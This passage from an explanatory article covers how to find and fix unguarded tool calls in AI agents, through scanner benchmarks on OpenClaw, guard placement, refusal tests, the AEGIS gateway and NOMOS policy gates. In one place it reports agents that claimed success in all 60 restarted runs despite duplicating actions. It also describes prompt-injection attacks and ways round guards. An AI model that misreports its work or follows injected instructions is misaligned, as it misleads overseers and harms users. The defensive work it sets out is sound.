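  if (filename.startsWith(".")) return null;   // skip hidden files
  return fs.readFileSync(path.join(notesDir, filename));
}
```

The rule would report the function if not for the `startsWith` call in the first line of the body. But that check only skips hidden files, so a request for `a/../../secrets.txt` still reads a file outside the notes folder.

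### The test on OpenClaw's advisories

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on OpenClaw, which published 602 security advisories (public notices of flaws) between 31 January and 15 May 2026. For each advisory, they looked for the change that repaired the flaw and took the affected files from just before it. They couldn't find the repair for 130 advisories, and another 26 involved no JavaScript or TypeScript, which left 446. In an appendix, they count only 365 advisories with a linked repair and don't explain how that fits with 446.

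The researchers wrote their rules from the 229 advisories published before 1 April. They collected the other 217 only after finishing the rules, and ran the test on them once. This guards against rules that detect only the flaws they were written from. The table gives the number of advisories each scanner detected.

| Scanner | 229 earlier advisories | 217 later advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, existing rules | 58 (25.3%) | 47 (21.7%) |
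| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 150 (65.5%) | 145 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL, existing rules | 28 (12.2%) | 30 (13.8%) |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 181 (79.0%) | 163 (75.1%) |

Recall on the later advisories is about as high as on the earlier ones, so the rules carry over to new flaws in OpenClaw. They may not carry over to other agents, because some rules recognise a guard by helper names such as `redactUrl` and `isPrivateIp`, which other projects may not use. Zhang and colleagues expect many of the rules to transfer but haven't tested them on other agents.

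Authorization flaws are the closest match to unguarded tool calls. The next table covers all 446 advisories, including those the researchers used to write the rules. The codes come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws.

| Kind of flaw | Advisories | Semgrep, before and after adding ClawAudit | CodeQL, before and after adding ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
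| Authorization bypass (CWE-863) | 77 | 23.4% → 58.4% | 9.1% → 80.5% |
| Missing authorization (CWE-285) | 18 | 16.7% → 66.7% | 0% → 83.3% |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 10 | 10.0% → 50.0% | 0% → 40.0% |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 10 | 50.0% → 80.0% | 30.0% → 100% |
| Access to a record through an identifier the user controls (CWE-639) | 10 | 40.0% → 50.0% | 0% → 60.0% |

The paper's main text highlights the 83.3 per cent recall for missing authorization, but an appendix lists a second category with the same label and a recall of 40 per cent. Across both categories, CodeQL with ClawAudit detected 19 of 28 flaws, or 68 per cent. For authorization bypass, recall on the 37 later advisories alone was 70 per cent for Semgrep and 81 per cent for CodeQL, so that result doesn't depend on the advisories the rules were based on.

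CodeQL's lead on authorization may come from rules that cover more operations, or that report more often in the files that matter. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to CodeQL's ability to recognise guards in helper functions, but that explanation is doubtful because a rule that recognises more guards reports fewer functions. This should reduce false alarms but can't by itself find more flaws.

Many of these flaws also don't involve a model choosing a tool. An authorization flaw in OpenClaw, for example, can let a stranger on the network use a function meant for the owner. The results are evidence of how well scanners find missing checks in agent software, which is a wider category than unguarded tool calls.

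### What counts as a detection

An advisory counts as detected if the scanner reports anything in any file that the repair changed. Suppose the shop repairs a missing balance check in `refunds.py`, and a scanner had reported a line in the same file that writes a customer's address to a log. The rule would count the missing balance check as detected, even though the scanner reported a different problem.

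Zhang and colleagues chose the rule because a repair often moves code around, so a scanner can identify the right problem a few lines from the change. They acknowledge that the rule can count unrelated findings. It can also miss correct ones if the scanner reports a flaw's cause in one file but the programmers repaired the flaw in another.

Chance alone could produce many detections. Across the whole OpenClaw repository, ClawAudit produced about one finding for every four or five files. If one file in five had a finding and a repair touched three files, the chance that at least one of them had a finding would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. This is only a rough illustration, because findings cluster and files that need security repairs are probably riskier than average. Still, 49 per cent is high enough to make the 67 and 75 per cent figures hard to interpret.

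The paper's own results add to the doubt. In 16 advisories, the fault is a missing entry in a list of forbidden values. The researchers explain that this faulty code has the same form as correct code, yet the paper counts eight of the 16 as detected by CodeQL with ClawAudit. Some of these files may have had a second, related fault that a rule could match. In others, a rule probably matched something else by chance.

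Running the same rules on the repaired files would help show which findings were related to the flaw, since any that remained probably were not. The benchmark doesn't do this, or test the rules on similar files with no known flaw, so its recall figures are best used to compare sets of rules. They show that the new rules clearly direct an auditor to more of the right files than the existing ones do.

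### The scan of live code

The researchers also ran ClawAudit on the complete OpenClaw code as of 5 June 2026, which had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Semgrep produced 3,473 findings outside test files and CodeQL produced 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 from each, and in each sample only three had the pattern the rule describes, a precision of 12 per cent. The reviewer didn't establish that anyone could exploit them.

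The sample's 12 per cent rate cannot be used to estimate how many of the 3,473 findings in OpenClaw are real flaws, because the researchers stratified the sample by rule. A rule with few findings could have as much influence on the sample as a rule with hundreds. The six real findings came from six different narrow rules, one of which looks for authorization functions that allow access by default. None came from the high-volume rules, including the `path.join` rule.

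Suppose a scan produces 1,000 findings, 900 from one broad rule and ten from each of ten narrow rules. A reviewer checks one finding per rule, and three of the 11 are real, all from narrow rules. If that 27 per cent rate held for the whole scan, about 273 findings would be real. But if none of the broad rule's findings are real and 30 per cent of the 100 narrow findings are, the correct total is 30.

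OpenClaw could also have more real flaws than the sample suggests. If 2 per cent of a broad rule's 1,000 findings were real, there would be 20 flaws, and a reviewer who checked two findings at random would miss all 20 about 96 per cent of the time. Even if a reviewer checked 25 random findings and three were real, the rule's precision (the share of its findings that are real) could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 per cent.

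Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the false alarms. Most rules rely on a variable's name to identify values that come from outside, so they flag trusted settings with suspicious names. Programmers often put a guard in a separate module, where the rules don't detect it. The researchers also made the rules broad to miss as few flaws as possible.

The second reason also applies to the diplomat scanners. OpenClaw's programmers keep some checks in helper modules, so some of the 332 OpenClaw functions that Guarnelli counted as unchecked may have checks there. The two scans don't measure the same thing, so the 12 per cent can't be used to correct his figure.

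Taint analysis should reduce the first kind of false alarm, but it was impractical on code of this size. Of the 104 security queries that come with CodeQL, 21, including the ones for command injection, didn't finish within four hours each. ClawAudit's own queries took seconds to minutes. Zhang and colleagues stress that this result applies to their set-up and time limit.

### Missing checks that leave no trace

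Some missing checks would escape even a scanner that followed every path perfectly. Suppose the shop's refund tool looks like this:

```python
BLOCKED = {"acct_4410", "acct_7702"}

def issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination):
    order = ORDERS[order_id]
    if destination in BLOCKED or not within_balance(order, amount):
        raise Refused
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, destination)
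```

The function checks the destination and amount before every refund and acts on the result, but it has at least two flaws. `acct_9931` belongs to a fraudster and should be on the list. The function also doesn't check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in, so the model can refund 40 dollars for somebody else's order.

The first flaw is an incomplete list. If `acct_9931` belonged to an honest customer, the same code would be correct, so a scanner would need the shop's fraud records to detect the flaw. For lists that many programs share, such as private network addresses that an agent mustn't contact, Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting the expected entries from earlier advisories.

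A missing ownership check is a little easier to detect. If the shop's other functions all call `require_owner(order_id, customer)` before touching an order, its absence here suggests that a check is missing. A scanner can search for that name or infer the rule from the functions that follow it. If no function in the program checks ownership, the code contains no hint that orders have owners.

Unstated policy is the hardest case because a rule that only employees know doesn't appear in the program. Secrets can be hard to spot for the same reason. A function that writes `reference` to a log leaks a secret if the value is a password-reset code, but is harmless if it is an order number.

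Somebody has to supply the intended rule, because better tracing of data or calls wouldn't solve these problems. Zhang and colleagues propose inferring candidate rules from existing permission checks and repaired code. One such rule might be that every operation on a workspace must follow a check that ties it to the current user. A language model could draft the rules from an advisory and its repair, and a person would review them. The researchers haven't tested these proposals.

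### A better way to count

To measure how common unguarded tool calls are, researchers would choose finished applications at random from a defined list and count frameworks separately. For each application, they would list the tools that a model can request and trace each one to its side effects. That would give the total that Guarnelli's figures lack, and the researchers could break it down by type of action, such as payments, emails and deletions.

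Reviewers would also have to define in advance which calls count as wrong. For a refund tool, these might be a refund above the remaining balance, a refund on another customer's order, or a repeat of the same refund. A scanner could first sort the calls into those with a visible guard and those without one, and reviewers would then check random samples from both groups. They would need access to the middleware, the gateway settings and the permissions of the accounts the agent uses. Where a test service exists, they could send the wrong calls and see whether they go through.

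Suppose a scanner finds 2,000 model-reachable side effects, 1,400 with no visible guard and 600 with one. Reviewers check 200 from each group. They find no effective guard anywhere for half of the first sample, and for a fifth of the second, where the guards don't stop the calls they should. The estimate is then 1,400 × 0.5 + 600 × 0.2 = 820 side effects without an effective guard, or 41 per cent, compared with 70 per cent from the scanner's count alone.

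With samples of that size, the margin of error would be about five percentage points if the functions were independent. But functions in the same project are not independent, because a single gateway can protect every tool in it. The researchers would therefore do better to include 100 small applications than five large ones, even with the same number of functions.

An easier first step would be to run a scanner on OpenClaw's code from January 2026 and compare how often the reported functions later needed a security repair with how often unreported functions of similar size did. This would show whether "no visible guard" predicts a flaw better than chance, although it would miss real flaws that nobody has discovered.

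## From a scan finding to a working guard

Suppose the shop scans its support agent before launch, and the report lists `issue_refund` as a function with a side effect and no visible guard. Both of Guarnelli's scanners can write such findings to an inventory file called `toolcalls.yaml`. The shop's entry would look roughly like this:

```yaml
- function: issue_refund
  file: agent.py
  line: 7
  actions:
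    - "return payments.refund(order_id, amount, destination)"
  checks: []
  missing:
    - no bounds on amount
    - no rate limit
    - no idempotency key
```

The entry doesn't include the order's remaining balance, because a general-purpose scanner has no information about the shop's order records. A developer who only worked through the `missing` list might cap refunds at 500 dollars, and the agent could still refund 400 dollars on the 40-dollar order. Someone therefore has to work out what the finding means for this shop before anyone writes code.

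### Triage

The first thing to check is whether the model can request the function. It can request `issue_refund` because that function is in the shop's `TOOLS` table. The nightly script that retries failed refunds would also appear in a scan of every function, but no tool call starts it, so that finding can wait. *kiff-scan* has an `explain` command that prints the path it followed from a tool to the action. If a framework fills its tool table at run time, it is more reliable to start the agent and read the tool definitions it sends to the model.

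The next step is to estimate the most damage that a single call and a series of calls could do. The original `issue_refund` has no limit on either, so one call could send 4,000 dollars to a stranger, and a loop could empty the payment account. The two estimates can differ a lot. If the shop had a tool that issued 5-dollar vouchers, a single bad call would hardly matter, but 10,000 calls would cost 50,000 dollars. That tool would need a limit on the number of vouchers more than a check on each one.

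The developer then looks for a guard that the scanner couldn't see, following the call back through the dispatcher and the framework's approval settings, and forward through the `payments` library, any gateway and the payment company's server. At each point, the developer asks whether the code would refuse a specific call, such as a 400-dollar refund on order 1001. If the developer only asks whether the dispatcher validates refunds, the answer can truthfully be yes, because `check_shape` is a kind of validation.

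The last step is to find out who can confirm the answer. The agent's developer can read the dispatcher, but perhaps only the payments team knows what the library does, and only the person who manages the payment account can see what its key allows. Testing the answer is more reliable than taking someone's word for it. If the payments team believes that the payment company rejects refunds larger than the charge, they can try one on a test order. If the refund goes through, the finding is real and the shop has to fix it.

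### Inventories and baselines

Guarnelli compares `toolcalls.yaml`, an inventory of what the agent can do, to `package-lock.json`, which records the outside libraries a program uses. Developers store the inventory with the source code and update it with each scan. If someone later adds a function that deletes customer records, a new entry appears in the changes that a colleague reviews.

The scan can also run as part of the build, the automated process that tests each proposed change. With the option `--fail-on-unchecked`, the build fails if the scan finds an unchecked function. An older project might have hundreds of unchecked functions on the first day, and a failing build would stop all other work. To avoid this, *diplomat-agent* uses a stored `toolcalls.yaml` as a baseline, and only new findings fail the build.

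Agent Audit, the taint scanner for Python agents, has a similar baseline option, and Zhang and colleagues let teams choose how severe a finding must be to fail the build. By default, *kiff-scan*'s ready-made GitHub check posts its findings without failing the build. Its developers expect teams to go through their existing findings before they set it to fail builds.

A baseline records old findings whether or not anyone has reviewed them. If the shop's first stored inventory includes `issue_refund` and nobody triages the list, every later build can pass with the refund tool still unguarded. The shop should at least triage payments, emails and deletions before it accepts a baseline, and give each remaining entry an owner and a deadline.

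### Annotations that go out of date

Suppose that triage had found a real guard instead. The shop's dispatcher calls `require_balance` before every refund, but the scanner examines only `issue_refund` and the functions it calls. The developer can record this in a comment:

```python
# checked:ok — protected by require_balance in dispatch
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination):
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, destination)
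```

The next scan moves the function to the "confirmed" group. Developers can't easily avoid such comments, because even version 0.5.0 of *diplomat-agent* traces only some calls between functions. According to its project page, users should annotate the guards that the tool can't find.

Six months later, another developer replaces the shop's dispatcher with one from a framework and deletes the old file, including the call to `require_balance`. Nothing in `issue_refund` has changed. The comment still refers to a guard that no longer exists, the scanner still counts the function as confirmed, and the build passes. A scan with `--diff-only`, which reads only changed files, may not open the file that contains `issue_refund`.

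Research on older scanners gives some reason to distrust such comments. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined 1,425 open-source Java projects whose developers had suppressed some of a bug scanner's warnings. Only a minor share of the suppressions were for false alarms, and many left problems in the code to be dealt with later. This suggests that developers often suppress correct warnings, though the proportions may be different for agents because the study covered ordinary Java bugs.

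### A test that exercises the refusal

A comment can't detect that someone has removed the guard, but a test can. This one sends the dispatcher a refund that it should refuse:

```python
def test_refund_above_balance(fake_payments):
    call = {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "1001", "amount": 400.00,
                          "destination": "original_card"}}
    with pytest.raises(Refused):
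        dispatch(call)
    assert fake_payments.sent == []
```

`fake_payments` replaces the payment library in the test. It records each request and moves no money. The test passes only if the dispatcher raises `Refused` and `fake_payments` has received no request. The last line checks for requests because a function that pays first and checks the balance afterwards also raises `Refused`. If the new dispatcher lacks the balance check, the test fails and stops the build.

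A second test should request the correct 40-dollar refund and confirm that exactly one payment goes out. Without it, a guard that refuses everything would pass. Counting payments matters more than reading the agent's reply. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes 60 runs in which researchers killed an agent's process partway through and restarted it. All 60 reported success, even though some had carried out an action twice.

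The shop can find more test cases by changing one argument of a correct call at a time, as *Ajar* (2026) does to test defences for agents. It sets numbers to their limits, omits arguments or gives them the wrong type. For the refund, 40.00 should be allowed and 40.01 should be refused. This method misses a guard that fails only when several arguments change together. Suppose the shop's code skips the balance check for store credit. The guard refuses 400 dollars to the original card and correctly allows 40 dollars in store credit, so both tests pass, but it would also allow 400 dollars in store credit.

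The tests may be too weak to catch a missing guard. To find out, the developer can delete the balance check and run them. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* describes doing this with 43 tests, all of which passed on the intact program. Switching off five protective mechanisms, one at a time, made between two and 15 tests fail each time, and four failed when the program ignored refusals. The paper cautions that five deliberate faults can't show that a set of tests is complete. For the shop, though, deleting one line is enough to show whether this particular test works.

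These tests give the dispatcher a fixed tool call and don't involve a model. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) instead tests whole agents with written prompts. In its airline example, four of the 13 things to test are whether an agent avoids a tool it shouldn't use. Such tests are useful, but if the model doesn't make the forbidden call, the guard never runs and so isn't tested.

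The developer can name the test in the annotation, for example `checked:ok — see test_refund_above_balance`. The scanner won't check that the test exists, but a reviewer can find and run it.

### Where to put the repair

The shop can add the missing check in the refund function, in the dispatcher, or in a gateway outside the program. The choice affects which calls the guard covers and how much a scanner can verify.

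| Place | Calls it covers | What a scanner can verify | What a person has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool function | All calls to that function, including the nightly script's | Every path to the payment passes the check | Whether each tool has the right check |
| Dispatcher | All tool calls that go through it | No other code calls the tools or the payment library | The rules for each tool, and any route the scanner can't follow |
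| Outside gateway | All calls that reach it | The program connects to the gateway | The gateway's rules and settings, and any route around it |

A repair in the function could look like this:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination):
    with order_lock(order_id):        # one refund at a time per order
        order = ORDERS[order_id]
        if destination != "original_card":
            raise Refused
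        if not within_balance(order, amount):
            raise Refused
        order["refunded"] += amount
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, destination)
```

The function records the refund before it contacts the payment company. If the payment then fails, the order still counts as refunded and an employee has to correct it, which is usually cheaper than paying the refund twice.

A path-aware scanner can verify this version, because the check and the payment are in the same function. When the next scan updates `toolcalls.yaml`, the reviewer sees the new check in the inventory alongside the code. But a finding can also disappear without a repair. In its developers' test on ten public repositories with 17 known findings, *kiff-scan* missed six, all because the dangerous call was in another file. If the shop merely moved the payment line to a separate file, the scanner might stop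 reporting it.

`issue_refund` can't check whether the order belongs to the customer who wrote in, since it doesn't know who that is. The dispatcher can, if the application gives it the customer's verified identity:

```python
GUARDS = {
    "lookup_order": require_owner,
    "send_email": require_known_address,
    "issue_refund": require_owner,
}

def dispatch(call, customer):
    guard = GUARDS[call["name"]]           # no entry: error, nothing runs
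    tool = TOOLS[call["name"]]
    check_shape(tool, call["arguments"])
    guard(call["arguments"], customer)     # raises Refused
    return tool(**call["arguments"])
```

This arrangement fails closed. If a developer registers a new tool and forgets to give it a guard, the lookup in `GUARDS` raises an error and the tool doesn't run.

Like the sandbox wrappers that Adam and colleagues propose, it also makes scanning much easier, because people review the dispatcher and its table of guards, and the scanner only has to determine whether any call bypasses them. The scanner can look for code outside `dispatch` that calls a tool or imports the payment library. That search would find the nightly script, which skips the ownership check. It could still miss a function that the program looks up by name at runtime, or a shell command that uses the payment key. Keeping the key in a separate process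 that accepts requests only from the dispatcher would block those routes too.

A gateway moves the decision to allow or block a tool call out of the agent's program. Yuan and colleagues released AEGIS, an open-source example, in March 2026. A developer adds two lines of code to import and start it, and AEGIS then modifies the libraries the program uses to contact models. When a model's response contains a tool call, the modified library sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway and pauses the agent until the gateway responds.

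The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, including text in nested structures. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as an added database command or a file path that leads out of a folder, and then applies the operator's policies. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, who sees the full arguments and has five minutes to decide. The operator should confirm that the gateway blocks the call if the person doesn't respond in time.

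Yuan and colleagues report that AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in their test, but they chose the attacks from known techniques, and we can infer little about refunds from the result. A 400-dollar refund contains no suspicious text. A policy could cap the amount, but the published design checks a call's arguments and doesn't look up the order. The gateway also limits each agent to 100 requests a minute, which wouldn't stop a loop that issues a refund every five seconds, or 12 a minute.

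AEGIS doesn't cover calls made outside the modified libraries. The nightly script calls `issue_refund` without a model, so the gateway never receives the request. A scanner could check that the agent's program starts AEGIS, but reading the policies requires access to the server that stores them.

For this shop, the best place for the balance check is the refund function, where it also covers the script. The ownership check belongs in the dispatcher. A gateway would be a reasonable addition if the shop ran several agents and wanted one place to hold large refunds for approval.

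### Guards that don't work

A new guard can be wrong too. NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues built to turn written policies into checks on tool calls, provides unusually detailed evidence of how this happens. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. An LLM proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Ordinary code verifies each proposed rule and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. Rules that appear in only a minority of the five runs drop out.
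4. The remaining rules go into a gate that checks every tool call without an LLM.

Each rule names the tools it covers and a condition, such as "the user has confirmed". The rule blocks a call either while the condition is true or until it becomes true. The LLM has to pick the condition from a list that people have prepared. They have also prepared tables that show which tools can make each condition true and which arguments the condition reads. The verification in step 3 is a form of static analysis, since it compares the rule with these tables and the tools' schemas without running the agent.

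One clause in a retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start by looking up the customer's ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The LLM turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past the first step. NOMOS detected the deadlock because the rule blocked the tools that could satisfy its condition. It removed the two lookups from the rule and kept the rest.

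The table shows how many proposed rules had this or another structural fault.

| Fault | Airline, 79 proposed rules | Retail, 53 proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Needs a tool that doesn't exist | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool when it shouldn't | 11 | 2 |
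| Total repaired or rejected | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After NOMOS merged duplicates and counted the votes, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched verification off in a separate experiment, eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules couldn't work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, including writing a rule that would have permanently blocked all 14 airline tools.

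The verification checks one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other one needs. It also can't determine whether a rule matches the policy's meaning. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The LLM produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check, but the researchers caught the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks that the agent had completed successfully. The shop could likewise test a new guard on its employees' past refunds before turning it on.

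Replaying good calls can't reveal a missing rule. In the retail tests, the share of calls that broke the policy, among those that changed something, fell from 31 per cent without the gate (188 of 611) to 7 per cent with it (40 of 582). More than half of those 40 calls broke one of two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. One of these clauses restricts where a refund may go, so a scanner could correctly report that every call passed through the gate even though the gate would let a refund go to the wrong account.

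### Guards that are too strict

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while exposed to injected text meant to divert it. In the part that simulates a workspace in Slack, the messaging service, an initial rule against unknown recipients checked an argument called `recipient`. Several Slack tools have no such argument, so the rule never blocked them. An extra check found this fault and replaced the rule with a broader one, which blocks any action on a channel, person or web address that the user hasn't named.

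| Slack tests | Successful attacks | Useful tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 70.5% | 90.5% |
| Gate without the extra check | 14.3% (15 of 105) | 57.1% |
| Gate with the extra check | 0% | 14.3% |

The repair stopped the last 15 attacks, but the agent could now complete only a quarter as many useful tasks as it did with the faulty rule. The rule can't distinguish some legitimate actions from attacks, so it blocks both. For example, if a user asks the agent to summarise an article that a colleague has posted, the agent has to open a web address it found by reading, which is the same kind of action an attacker's injected instruction would trigger.

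Task completion fell much less where users name the target of an action themselves. Without an attack, it fell from 79 to 71 per cent in banking and from 75 to 70 per cent in travel, and both differences could be chance. These tests are small, the company behind NOMOS hasn't released the software, and its researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies. But they had little reason to exaggerate the loss on Slack, and a repeat of the gated run produced the same 14.3 per cent.

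A rule that the shop's agent may send refunds only to the original card should block little legitimate work, because nearly every legitimate refund goes there. A rule that the agent may email only addresses in the customer's message would block more. For example, the agent couldn't ask the courier about a lost parcel, because it gets the courier's address from the shop's records.

A sensible rule against reusing confirmations can also make a guard strict. The NOMOS gate accepts each confirmation only once. In one airline test, the customer confirmed a booking, the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the second. The agent then transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this by arguing that a retry may differ from what the customer approved, but the formatting error still made the customer wait.

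An operator who relaxes a guard after complaints has to check it again. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, who built the policy language Agenra, wrote 51 changes to agents' permissions to test whether each would keep existing tasks working. Their checks approved all 21 changes that kept the tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one. But a change can keep every task working and still be unsafe. In one example, raising the number of times an agent may send a report broke nothing, but it allowed the agent to send a second copy when the task called for only one. If the shop relaxes its refund rules, it should rerun its tests to confirm that the 40-dollar refund still goes through and the 400-dollar refund is still blocked.
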